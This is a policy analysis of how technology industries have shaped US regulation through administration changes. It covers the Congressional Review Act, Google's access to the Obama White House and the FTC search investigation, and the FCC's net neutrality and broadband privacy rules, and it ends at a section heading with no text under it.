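# How emerging technology industries shape US rules when administrations change, and what AI is repeating

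## What a new administration can change, and how an industry can reach it

In the United States, the president and federal agencies make most of the rules for a new technology, under general laws that Congress often passed decades before the technology existed. A new president can discard much of this work, some of it within hours and some only after years. An administration change (the handover from one president to the next, from the election campaign through the first year in office) is therefore an unusual opportunity for any company that dislikes its rules or wants rules it does not have. Young industries have more at stake than old ones because so little of the law on them is settled. Google, broadband carriers, financial technology firms, crypto companies and AI developers have all tried to use this opportunity since 2008, under presidents of both parties.

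How much such a company can gain depends first on the legal form of the policy it wants to change.

### From executive orders to statutes

The table ranks the main forms of federal policy from the easiest to undo to the hardest. The times are rough.

| Form of policy | Who can undo it | How long it takes | What a court can require |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order (a president's written instruction to the executive branch) | The president alone | A day | Almost nothing |
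| Guidance (an agency's statement of how it reads the law) | The head of the agency | Days or weeks | Usually little; sometimes reasons, if people relied on it |
| Pending enforcement case | The agency that brought it | Weeks or months | Very little |
| Notice-and-comment rule (a binding rule that follows a public draft and public comments) | The agency, by the same procedure | One to three years, then lawsuits | Public notice, answers to serious comments, a reasoned explanation |
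| Statute | Congress and the president | Years, often never | Only that the new law is constitutional |

An executive order binds federal agencies, but the next president can revoke it on the first day in office without giving a reason. Anything the agencies completed under the old order stays in force until someone undoes it separately.

A new administration can change guidance almost as easily. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency may change its interpretation of a rule without asking for comments. But in 2020 the Court set aside the first Trump administration's memorandum ending a program that protected immigrants who had arrived as children, because officials had not considered how much people relied on the program.

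Enforcement cases are a little odd in this ranking because dropping one is easy but can be permanent. A new agency head can drop a lawsuit quickly, and since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts have presumed that they cannot review a decision not to enforce. If the defendant has already answered the complaint, the agency needs the defendant's agreement or the judge's permission, but few defendants object. When an agency drops a case "with prejudice", no later administration can bring the same claims again, whereas a later president can reissue a revoked executive order in an afternoon.

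Notice-and-comment rules are harder for a new administration to undo. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) requires an agency to repeal a rule the way it made it, with a draft, a comment period and a statement of reasons, and it requires courts to strike down "arbitrary" decisions. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a car safety rule because the agency had not explained why it gave up on airbags. *FCC v. Fox* (2009) softened the test somewhat. An agency need not prove that its new policy is better than the old one, but it must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. It must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied on the old policy. An election can be why an agency reconsiders a rule, but the agency must still justify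 its decision.

Unfinished rules get no such protection. According to *The Congressional Review Act* (2024), by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, all recent administrations have told agencies right after the inauguration to halt unfinished regulations. Congress can also use spending bills to stop an agency from finishing or applying a rule.

Statutes last longest, mainly because Congress passes so few. Ordinary bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a vote by refusing to end debate. USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026) counts 149 laws between January 2025 and December 2, 2026, compared with an average of 455 per two-year term since 1981. An industry that fears the next election has good reason to want its gains in a statute.

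Policy on new technology tends to take the weaker forms. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes how rulemaking has become so slow and so exposed to lawsuits that agencies often use guidance and informal enforcement instead. Dickinson is skeptical of technology-specific law in general, but the point about procedure doesn't depend on that view. An agency that wants to address a fast-moving product this year rather than in three years will probably do so in a form that its next leaders can withdraw in a week.

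Until recently, independent commissions also changed hands slowly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has five Senate-confirmed commissioners on staggered seven-year terms, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). A president could remove one only for a cause such as neglect of duty, so a new administration might wait some time for a majority. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. The ruling covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service expects it to reach the members of dozens of other commissions (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). A separate ruling that day made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Congress can still dictate procedure, so even a commission whose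 members have all been replaced at once must go through notice and comment before it can repeal a rule. It can change its guidance and its lawsuits without that process.

### The Congressional Review Act, step by step

Congress can cancel a rule from a president's last months in office much more easily than the table suggests. The Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996 lets it cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority. In an invented example, the Commerce Department issues a rule in the fall of 2024 requiring developers of frontier models (AI models among the most capable at the time) to report their safety tests. The time periods below come from the Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning* (2026), and the 2025 dates follow the Service's earlier estimates.

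1. October 15, 2024: the department publishes the rule and sends it to both houses of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor. It cannot take effect otherwise.
2. January 3, 2025: Congress adjourns for the last time. Fewer than 60 working days have passed in at least one chamber since the rule arrived, so the rule falls into the "lookback" period, and the new Congress gets a full review period of its own.
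3. Around the end of January: the new session reaches its 15th working day. The law treats the rule as if it had arrived that day, and every clock starts again.
4. Some 20 days later: if a Senate committee is sitting on a resolution to disapprove the rule, 30 senators can sign a petition to take it away from the committee.
5. Late March: the 60 calendar days for introducing a resolution run out.
6. Late May or early June: the Senate reaches the end of its 60 session days for voting without a filibuster.
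7. If both houses have passed the resolution and the president signs it, the rule is void, and the law treats it as never having had any effect. The department may not issue it again in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

If the department had finished a few months earlier, in June 2024, the review period would have run out under President Biden, who would have vetoed any resolution to overturn the rule. The Trump administration would then have had to repeal it through notice and comment.

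Because presidents can veto CRA resolutions and rarely sign away their own agencies' rules, the CRA matters mainly at a handover, and mainly when one party takes both the White House and Congress. The Congressional Research Service found that 18 of the first 20 rules Congress overturned this way came from an outgoing administration. George W. Bush signed one resolution, Obama none and Biden three, as Brugger reports in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* (2026). President Trump signed 16 in his first term and 22 in 2025, which together made up 38 of the 42 that Ballotpedia (2025) had counted by that December. DeSilver (2026), in *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, counted 121 laws enacted by the current Congress as of mid-October 2026, and nearly a fifth of them were CRA resolutions.

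Each resolution must reject one whole rule in fixed wording, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021), so Congress cannot keep the parts it likes. The House has no fast track, so its majority leaders choose which rules to target. The act also bars courts from reviewing what Congress does under it, so Congress does not have to give the reasoned explanation that a court would demand from an agency.

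Outgoing administrations plan around all this. Under Biden, Richard Revesz ran the White House office that reviews regulations. In The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026), he and a co-author write that the office pushed the most important rules out early in 2024, before the lookback period opened on August 16. They count more than 100 major rules that agencies issued after that date without a court-approved deadline, and say that Congress disapproved only two of them. Revesz is assessing his own work, and the number could be low partly because Congress was short of floor time. Still, the highest-profile Biden rules are not on the list of 22.

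The same analysis shows that Congress has used the act against older actions than its time limits seem to allow. Nine of the 22 resolutions targeted actions that the Biden administration had never sent to Congress because it did not regard them as rules. Six were land-use plans, the oldest from 2022. Once the GAO decided that these were rules, the Senate counted its time limit from that decision. The other three were permissions for California to set its own vehicle emission standards, which Congress canceled even though the GAO and the Senate's parliamentarian had both said they were not rules. The Regulatory Review article calls this unlawful and finds no obvious limit on how far back Congress could go, short of 1996. Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a right-leaning legal group, told Brugger that agencies should have submitted such actions in the first place, and that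 the wider reading keeps agencies answerable to elected officials. Whoever is right, Congress may now be able to cancel old guidance that was never sent to it.

How long a disapproval binds an agency is still in dispute. In 2017, Congress used the CRA against a large Federal Communications Commission (FCC) privacy rule that included a section on data breaches. When the FCC later adopted new rules on data breaches alone, telecom companies sued. A panel of judges sided with the FCC in 2025, but the Sixth Circuit vacated that decision in a July 31 order, *Ohio Telecom Ass'n et al. v. FCC et al* (2026), so that the full court could hear the case. The judges asked both sides hard questions at the October argument, as Neenan reported in *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act* (2026). The usual test compares the whole new rule with the whole old one. In the Yale Journal on Regulation's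 *Congress Disapproved an Omnibus Rule* (2026), Max Sarinsky warns that the companies' test would bar an agency from readopting any provision of a disapproved rule, even one to which no member of Congress had objected. If the companies win, a CRA resolution would be nearly as durable as a statute forbidding every provision of the rule, though it needs only a simple majority to pass.

### How a company gets to the people who decide

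An industry's first chance to reach a new administration comes in the roughly 75 days between the election and the inauguration, when the president-elect sends agency review teams into the departments. The teams interview career officials, read briefing papers and recommend what the new leadership should keep, change or stop. Many members are volunteers from law firms, think tanks and companies. They are not federal employees, so the criminal law on conflicts of interest does not cover them. They work under an ethics plan that the transition team writes itself.

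A new president also fills about 4,000 political posts. Some 1,300 of them need Senate confirmation, which requires financial disclosure and a public hearing and usually takes months. In the meantime, the president can name acting officials under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, for up to 300 days if the post was empty when the administration began. An acting head can withdraw guidance and drop lawsuits before the Senate has voted on anyone. Many people in these posts come from the industry they will oversee or go there afterward, a pattern known as the revolving door. A hire from industry does not prove much by itself, because agencies need people who understand the technology, and most of those people work for the companies that make it.

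Some people join the government without leaving their companies, as special government employees. These temporary federal officials may work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, and they may keep a private job and its pay under looser ethics rules. Any day with more than trivial work counts toward the limit, even if the work is unpaid. In a September letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) calculated that someone who started on January 20 and worked every business day would have reached the limit on July 25. The limit depends heavily on honest counting, and the daily count need not be public.

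Special government employees remain subject to section 208 of the federal criminal code, which bars officials from working on a matter that affects their own financial interests or those of a spouse, minor child or outside employer. But the appointing official can grant an ethics waiver, which is written permission to take part anyway, after finding that the interest is not large enough to affect the person's integrity in the job. David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, served as a special government employee with such a waiver. For members of advisory committees, the official can instead find that the need for their services outweighs the conflict. Some presidents have added their own ethics pledges.

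An industry can also spend money on elections. A company may not give to a candidate for federal office, and an individual may give a candidate only $3,500 per election in the 2026 cycle. Neither limit applies to donations to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court applied the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision to groups that only spend independently. They must name their donors, though a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own backers secret. Super PACs are best suited to influencing Congress, and therefore the bottom row of the table. A well-funded super PAC can also influence legislators without contacting them, since those who have seen it defeat a colleague may fear being next.

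Inaugural committees pay for the parades and balls when a president takes office. They too may accept any amount from people and companies, including federal contractors, who may not give to super PACs. Only foreign donors are barred. The committee must report donations of $200 or more within 90 days after the ceremony. Unlike campaign donors, inaugural donors already know who won, so they can't be giving to change the result. Their remaining motives are to gain goodwill or access, or to avoid standing out by refusing.

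Lobbying and public comments are better documented. Lobbyists must register and file quarterly reports of their clients, issues and fees. Comments on a draft rule are public, and the agency has to answer the significant ones or risk losing in court. This favors those who can pay for long legal and technical arguments.

### Influence, conviction or a bad rule

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Mancur Olson had already offered one reason in 1965. A few firms each stand to gain a great deal, while each voter loses too little to fight over it. Dickinson applies both ideas to the large technology companies and expects the companies to shape the rules that lawmakers aim at them. This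 classic kind of capture adds rules that keep smaller rivals out. After an election, capture can also mean removing rules or preventing new ones.

The last part of the definition is the hardest. Suppose a new administration drops a rule that an industry had spent money fighting. The industry may have caused the reversal. Or the winning party may have opposed the rule all along, told voters so, and kept its word. Or the rule may have rested on thin evidence or doubtful legal authority, and any competent successor would have fixed it. Real cases often mix all of these, but some evidence favors one explanation over another.

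Dates are probably the most useful evidence of whether an industry influenced a policy reversal. If a party's platform, bills and votes already supported the new policy before the industry's money and people arrived, influence isn't needed to explain the reversal. If the party changed its position afterward, the reversal is much harder to explain without influence. Even early agreement doesn't rule influence out, because donors pick politicians who already agree with them, and their money may still affect which campaign promises get attention in the first month.

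Industry influence is also harder to identify when a decision fits the administration's general policy. According to The Regulatory Review, 18 of the 22 CRA resolutions of 2025 concerned the environment. That pattern fits both long-standing Republican policy and the wishes of oil, gas and mining companies, so the list as a whole is not enough to separate the two explanations. If a party exempted one industry while otherwise tightening the rules, that would be stronger evidence of industry influence. So would text in a final rule that follows a company's draft and appears nowhere in the party's earlier statements.

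The best evidence that officials repealed a rule because it was weak is criticism made before the election by people with no stake in it, such as judges, inspectors general, career staff and academics. A repeal that survives in court shows that there was a lawful case for it, but not that officials acted for that reason. A court finding that the agency ignored its own evidence counts against this explanation.

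An industry's failed requests matter as much as its successful ones in judging its influence. If an industry asked for ten things and got three, a study of only those three will overstate the industry's influence. The records needed to compare requests with results are very uneven. Repealing a notice-and-comment rule leaves a public file of drafts, comments and replies. A new administration's quickest tools are revoking an order, dropping a lawsuit and using a CRA resolution, which has fixed wording, and each may leave only a page or two.

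## Google and the Obama administration, 2008 to 2016

Google was ten years old when Barack Obama won the presidency in 2008. Congress had passed hardly any law about search engines, so the company had no old rule to get rid of. It wanted net neutrality, a rule to stop broadband carriers from favoring some internet traffic over the rest, and it wanted antitrust officials to leave its search business alone. Being left alone mattered more to its revenue and depended on officials deciding not to sue.

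### Campaigns, hires and meetings

Obama presented his innovation agenda at Google's headquarters a year before the election, according to his campaign's *Tech Leaders Announce Support for Barack Obama* (2007). Mother Jones (2010) lists $803,436 in donations to him under Google's name, third after Goldman Sachs and Microsoft. The Los Angeles Times' *Barack Obama vacuums up tech-industry money* (2008) counted $562,000 from Google's California employees, more than from any other private workforce in the state, though less than 1% of the $84 million that Obama raised there. Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, advised the campaign informally and campaigned for Obama while calling the company "officially neutral". The Los Angeles Times (2008) also reported that Google spent $3 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2008.

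Schmidt met Obama a week after the inauguration and soon joined his council of science advisers, according to the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that began as the Google Transparency Project. The Benton Institute's *Google's Eric Schmidt Invests in Obama's Big Data Brains* describes how he recruited staff, chose technology and coached the campaign manager, Jim Messina, for the 2012 campaign. After the election he put several million dollars into Civis Analytics, a consulting firm that kept the core of the campaign's data team together. Federal law does not count a volunteer's time as a contribution, so donation totals omit help like his campaign work.

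People moved between Google and the administration in both directions. Andrew McLaughlin, who ran Google's global public policy, became deputy chief technology officer at the White House in 2009. Megan Smith, a Google vice president, became chief technology officer in 2014, and Michelle Lee, once Google's head of patents, later ran the Patent and Trademark Office. Jared Cohen left the State Department to run Google's in-house think tank. The Tech Transparency Project found four White House officials with Google ties who met with the company within six months of their appointment and had no ethics waivers on the public list. It concluded that they seemed to have broken the president's ethics pledge. Alex Macgillivray is a weak example because he had left Google for Twitter five years before his appointment, and the pledge counted only employers from the previous two years.

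The best-known figures on Google's access come from the Tech Transparency Project's *Google's White House Meetings*, which draws on visitor logs. It counts 427 visits between January 2009 and October 2015, or more than one a week, of which 363 were by Google employees and 64 by employees of companies that Schmidt owned. At least 21 were small meetings with Obama. An earlier Wall Street Journal count, reported by Fortune (2015), found about 230 meetings with Google employees, which became more frequent in late 2012, while the company was under antitrust investigation. Oracle, which was suing Google over its Android phone software, later confirmed that it had helped fund the Tech Transparency Project's work. This funding is a reason to check the project's interpretations, but the visitor logs are government records.

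Visitor logs give names and times but not what anyone discussed, so the project, by its own account, inferred likely topics from who attended and from other public records. Some of the visitors were software engineers, and people from both Google and Civis helped repair HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website, after its failed launch in 2013. A raw total of visits also lacks a comparison. The Tech Transparency Project's *Google's Access in Perspective* provides one by looking only at the top policy staff of the 50 biggest lobbying spenders. Google's Johanna Shelton had 128 White House meetings, and the next most frequent visitor, from the insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield, had 75. So Google's access was unusual even among companies that lobby heavily. It is harder to tell whether it was unusual for a president's favorite industry, because the Trump administration stopped releasing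 the logs in 2017, as PolitiFact reported.

### The McLaughlin reprimand

Obama's pledge barred appointees for two years from working on matters "directly and substantially related" to a former employer. An early test involved McLaughlin, who had come from Google. In February 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network that exposed the names of people Gmail users corresponded with. A website published McLaughlin's contacts, which included senior Google executives. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that had opposed his appointment, then requested his emails under the Freedom of Information Act. The White House science office released them on May 10 and reprimanded him.

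In *White House and Google*, Parloff (2010) reviewed McLaughlin's emails. The reprimand rested on three exchanges with Alan Davidson, then Google's head of public policy. In one, Davidson complained that officials had invited media executives but nobody from Google to a discussion of copyright enforcement, and asked whom he could "grump to" about it. In another, which Consumer Watchdog quoted, Davidson told McLaughlin that a coalition including Google would support him against criticism of his remarks on net neutrality, and McLaughlin replied that the White House "seems willing to push back hard". The office excused his far more frequent emails with Vint Cerf, another Google executive, because Cerf chaired a federal advisory committee, though Parloff found little in them about the committee's business. But McLaughlin ignored three other Google employees who wrote to him and turned down a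 fourth's invitation to a reception.

The White House said the contacts had no influence on policy. Parloff thought most of the emails were innocuous and noted that Obama had clearly supported net neutrality since the campaign, so McLaughlin did not need to win him over. The copyright exchange even suggests that Google was losing an argument. The administration enforced the pledge, but only after a software flaw and an outside group had exposed the breach, and the penalty was a reprimand and some training. House Democrats blocked a Republican attempt to question McLaughlin, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Ex-Googler Leaves The White House*, and he stayed in his job until late that year. Parloff also doubted that a deputy chief technology officer could do the job while avoiding everything related to Google.

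### The search investigation

The Federal Trade Commission opened its investigation in June 2011. Rivals such as Yelp and Amazon had complained that Google placed its own shopping and local listings above theirs and copied their content. Microsoft, which owned the competing search engine Bing, complained about Google's contracts.

The lawyers in the FTC's Bureau of Competition gave their advice in a memo dated August 8, 2012, and a later memo dealt with phones. The table compares their advice with what the commissioners did.

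| Google's practice | The lawyers' advice | Result in January 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking its own services above rivals' | Do not sue | Closed |
| Copying rivals' reviews and ratings ("scraping") | Sue | Voluntary commitment to let websites opt out |
| Limiting tools that manage ads on Google and its rivals together | Sue | Voluntary commitment to drop the limits |
| Exclusive search and advertising deals with websites | Sue | No order or commitment |
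| Exclusive default deals on phones | Negotiate a binding order | No order or commitment |

In the FTC's 2012 memo, the lawyers called the ranking question "a close call". They were more confident about the rest of the case but acknowledged its weaknesses. They estimated that the exclusive website deals closed off between 20% and 66% of that market to rivals, with 52% as the most defensible figure, and admitted that the data were poor. Only three companies bound by such deals were clearly complaining about them. The lawyers also expected Google to argue in court that its service was free, that users could leave with one click, and that the disputed search features had improved the product. Courts had already dismissed several private lawsuits over Google's rankings and advertising. Even so, the lawyers concluded that Google's conduct had done "real harm to consumers and to innovation" and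 recommended a complaint.

The agency's economists wrote their own memo the same day and recommended closing the investigation. They argued that Google supplied only 10% to 20% of the traffic to specialized shopping and local sites, too little to shut them out, and that the new listings helped users. They considered mobile search a minor matter because it made up only about 8% of searches and users could switch search engines with "a few taps". The mobile share was about 17% in 2011 according to Google's own documents, and both Google and Microsoft expected mobile to overtake desktop search. One senior economist suggested finding out how much Google paid to be the default, because large payments would mean the position was valuable. Evidence at a later trial showed that Google paid Apple and other partners $26.3 billion in 2021. The senior economists mostly sided with their staff, though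 the bureau's director agreed with the lawyers about scraping. The general counsel thought it "may be a good case" but a novel one.

On January 3, 2013, all five commissioners, three Democrats and two Republicans, voted to close the search-ranking investigation. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google's Search Practices* (2013) concluded that Google had changed its results mainly to improve them, and that any harm to rivals was incidental. According to a footnote, three commissioners, a majority, had "strong concerns" about scraping, and two had them about the advertising limits. Yet the FTC accepted five-year promises in a letter instead of a formal order, and one of the three, Edith Ramirez, objected to that. The FTC's press release mentions the exclusive deals for desktop and mobile search only to say that the agency would not act on them. At the FTC's *Google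 Press Conference* (2013), officials defended the settlement as bringing faster and broader relief than any alternative.

The lawyers' advice was secret until March 2015, when the FTC accidentally sent the Journal every other page of the memo in answer to a records request. After the newspaper linked the closing of the investigation to Google's White House meetings, three commissioners replied in a statement that the decision on search had followed the advice of the competition bureau, the economists and the general counsel. This was true of the ranking complaint. But the commissioners understated the advice on other practices, saying only that "some" staff attorneys had "raised concerns", when the lawyers had recommended suing over three of them.

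Politico published a much fuller set of memos in 2021, and commentators predictably disagreed about whether the FTC should have closed its Google investigation. In *Records Show FTC Botched Google Antitrust Investigation* (2021), the privacy group EPIC accused the agency of ignoring its own staff and misjudging phones. Manne and Auer (2021) defended the closure in *The FTC Did Not ‘Fumble the Future’ in Its Google Search Investigation*, as did Google's own lawyer, Lipscomb (2021), in *The 2012 FTC staff papers*. In Wolters Kluwer's *Revisiting FTC’s 2013 Google Decision*, the legal scholar Christian Bergqvist thinks the decision reflected realistic doubts about winning in court and has aged well, but that the FTC should have insisted on commitments about Android.

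### From closure to a monopoly ruling

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, two weeks before President Trump lost his bid for reelection. The suit challenged the contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, including the kind of phone deal that the FTC had let pass in 2013, but it left out the complaint about search rankings. The Biden administration took the case to trial, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it keep Chrome and continue paying for default placement. Another judge ruled against Google over advertising technology and also refused to break up the company. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) argues that both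 remedies were far too lenient. Vaheesan's institute had filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

Both sides have appealed the search case, which has continued through two changes of president. Google wants the monopoly ruling overturned, arguing in its brief that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Federal enforcers want the court to uphold that ruling but reverse the decision letting Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The two sides have jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

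Nearly eight years passed between the FTC's decision and the lawsuit. New evidence explains part of the delay. By 2020 phones had become central to search and Google's payments for default status had grown enormously, so the government had a far stronger case than the FTC could have brought in 2012. But the FTC's lawyers already had the phone contracts and the forecasts of mobile growth. The agency could at least have asked Google for a commitment on the contracts, and not doing so looks like a serious misjudgment.

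The FTC's caution is also well documented. The economists and lawyers had set out their doubts by August 2012, before White House meetings increased late that year. Both Republican commissioners voted to close the investigation, and at the time no president could fire a commissioner over a policy disagreement. State attorneys general and some foreign regulators reached similar decisions, as Google and Search Engine Land's *Senator Mike Lee Opens Investigation Into Google-FTC Antitrust Outcome* noted. The Obama-era FTC also acted against Google in other cases. It put the company under 20 years of privacy audits over Buzz, and in August 2012 it imposed a $22.5 million penalty for misleading users of Apple's Safari browser. The penalty was a record for the agency then, but it equaled only about five hours of Google's revenue.

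The case that Google influenced the decision rests mostly on timing and closeness. The meetings increased as the decision approached, and a company with that much access may not need to ask for a favor if officials already share its view of the industry. The memos can't rule that out, but they show that the agency had its own reasons to hesitate. The delay also outlasted Google's friends in the White House, since almost half of the time between the closure and the lawsuit fell under President Trump. Any direct evidence of pressure would most likely be in the FTC's communications with the White House about the case, which EPIC requested in 2015.

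## Broadband rules that changed with each administration, 2015 to 2025

Google's other goal under President Obama, net neutrality, became a firm federal rule in 2015. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone, broadcast and broadband companies, repealed it in 2017, restored it in 2024 and lost it in court in January 2025. A second FCC rule, on what broadband carriers could do with their customers' data, lasted about five months and was never restored. The same Democratic majority wrote both rules, and largely the same companies fought them. But Congress could use the CRA only against the data rule, because the net neutrality rule was too old by the time Republicans took power.

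### Title I or Title II

A broadband carrier controls the last stretch of the network to a customer's home or phone, so it can block a website, slow it down ("throttling") or charge its owner for faster delivery. Net neutrality rules forbid all three. In 2005, for example, the FCC fined a carrier for blocking parts of its network that competing services used, according to the federal appeals ruling *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (9th Cir. 2022). Critics of the rules say they raise costs and discourage investment in networks.

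The Communications Act, which Congress last overhauled in 1996, contains no net neutrality provision. It sorts services into two categories. Title II covers "telecommunications services", such as ordinary phone lines. Companies that sell them are common carriers, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms, and the FCC has broad power over them. Title I covers "information services", which let customers create, store or retrieve information, and the FCC has very little power over these. Broadband has features of both, because it carries customers' data but also includes functions such as looking up website addresses. The FCC's power over broadband therefore depends almost entirely on which category applies.

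According to Mondaq, the FCC first adopted net neutrality principles in 2005, under George W. Bush, as voluntary guidelines. It tried to enforce them against a carrier in 2008. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out that attempt in 2010 and most of a formal rule in 2014, because broadband was still under Title I. In late 2014 Obama publicly urged the FCC to move broadband to Title II, and it did so a few months later.

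| FCC decision | President | Classification | Result in court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules adopted in 2010 | Obama | Title I | D.C. Circuit struck down most of them in 2014 |
| Rules adopted in 2015 | Obama | Title II | D.C. Circuit upheld them in 2016 |
| Repeal in 2017 | Trump | Title I | D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal in 2019, but not a ban on state rules |
| Rules restored in 2024 | Biden | Title II | Sixth Circuit struck them down in 2025 |

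One court upheld both the 2015 rules and their repeal, although they rested on opposite readings of the same statute. It could do so because of the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if they would have read it differently. In *Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to broadband. It found the definition ambiguous, accepted the Title I label and added that the FCC could change its mind later if it gave adequate reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that those two precedents made the FCC's reversals legally possible. Two of the judges who upheld the repeal in 2019 did so reluctantly, because they thought *Brand X* described a kind of broadband service that no longer existed.

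In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, requiring courts to decide for themselves what a statute means. The FCC had restored its rules two months earlier. In January 2025, the Sixth Circuit read the statutory definitions without deferring to the FCC and held that carriers "plainly" offer customers a capability to reach other people's content, which makes broadband an information service. The Supreme Court had said that older rulings upholding specific agency actions would stand, but the Sixth Circuit did not consider itself bound by *Brand X* because that case concerned a different FCC order. The court wrote that applying *Loper Bright* "means we can end the FCC's vacillations".

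The FCC now has almost no direct role in regulating home or mobile broadband unless Congress gives it one, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). Net neutrality groups decided in August 2025 not to appeal to the Supreme Court. A future Democratic majority could try again, but it would have to persuade another court to read the statute differently.

Delay badly hurt the 2024 rules. President Biden's FCC was split two to two for most of his term. His first nominee for the empty seat, Gigi Sohn, withdrew in March 2023 after 16 months. She blamed cable and media lobbyists, although Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat, had also opposed her. If the FCC had restored the rules in 2021, the courts would probably have judged them under *Chevron*, and a ruling upholding them might have survived *Loper Bright*. Keeping the seat empty may have helped the carriers more than any argument they made to the commission.

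The Republican Party's own views explain most of the 2017 repeal. House Republicans had voted in 2011 to use the Congressional Review Act to cancel earlier net neutrality rules, and Donald Trump attacked the policy on Twitter in 2014. The carriers had been lobbying for years and may have helped form those views, but any such influence did not depend on the 2016 election. Legal weakness in the old rule is a less convincing explanation, because the D.C. Circuit had upheld it in June 2016 and the Sixth Circuit's contrary reading came eight years later under a different standard. Judges have never split neatly by party on the question. Justice Antonin Scalia, a conservative, dissented in *Brand X* because he thought cable companies obviously sold a telecommunications service.

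### The privacy rules that Congress canceled

In October 2016, less than two weeks before the election, the FCC voted three to two for broadband privacy rules. Carriers would have needed a customer's explicit consent before using or selling sensitive information, including browsing history, app use and precise location. They would also have had to protect the data and report breaches. The FCC had the authority to adopt these rules only because broadband had moved to Title II, which has a privacy section. The same move had ended the FTC's oversight of the carriers' data practices, because the FTC has no authority over common carriers.

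The carriers' main objection, a fair one, was that Google and Facebook collected far more browsing data than most carriers did but remained under the FTC's looser approach. Defenders of the rules replied that avoiding a website is easier than avoiding an internet provider, which many households cannot change. A new FCC could have weighed those arguments in a fresh proceeding, as it did with net neutrality. That proceeding ran from May to December 2017 and ended in a long written decision that could be challenged in court.

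Congress acted faster, because the privacy rules were recent enough to be repealed under the Congressional Review Act (CRA). The Senate passed the repeal resolution by 50 votes to 48 on March 23, 2017, the House passed it by 215 to 205 five days later, and President Trump signed it on April 3. Most of the rules had not yet taken effect, and no court could review the decision.

The cancellation of the 2016 privacy rules was much harder to reverse than the net neutrality repeal because the CRA bars similar rules. When the FCC returned broadband to Title II in 2024, it regained the statute's general privacy section but could not reissue the 2016 rules. EPIC's *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025) argues that the general powers would probably have ended the sale of location data without consent, but the Sixth Circuit's ruling removed those powers. The FCC's narrower rules on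 data breaches are still in dispute before the same court. To restore the full privacy rules, Congress would have to lift the bar and give the FCC back its power over broadband.

### A former Verizon lawyer as chairman

Ajit Pai, the chairman who led the repeal, had been a lawyer at Verizon from 2001 to 2003, and opponents of the repeal constantly brought this up. Verizon had sued to overturn the 2010 net neutrality rules and benefited from the repeal of the rules that replaced them. But Pai left the company 14 years before he became chairman and spent most of that time in government. An ethics pledge like Obama's would not have covered a job that old. Obama had nominated Pai to a Republican seat on the commission in 2011.

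Pai had already formed his opinion by 2015, when he wrote a long dissent from that year's rules. In a speech a month after the 2016 election, he predicted that they would not last. Anyone who wanted the rules repealed could have picked him for those views, regardless of his résumé.

Past employers were an even worse guide to the decisions of his predecessor, Tom Wheeler. Wheeler had earlier run the main trade associations of the cable and wireless industries, which suggested he would favor the carriers, but he pushed through both the 2015 rules and the privacy rules. Both chairmen did roughly what the presidents who promoted them wanted.

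Pai's later career raises a different concern. By November 2025 he was president of CTIA, the wireless carriers' trade association (Free State Foundation, 2025). CTIA was one of four industry groups that had sued to block California's net neutrality law. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the industry while in office. But CTIA may simply have wanted someone who had always agreed with the association and knew the FCC. His hiring, more than four years after he left the agency, doesn't show which explanation is right. Any Republican chairman would probably have repealed the rules, since the other two Republicans on the commission voted for the repeal and the current chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed the Sixth Circuit's decision.

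### Eighteen million fake comments

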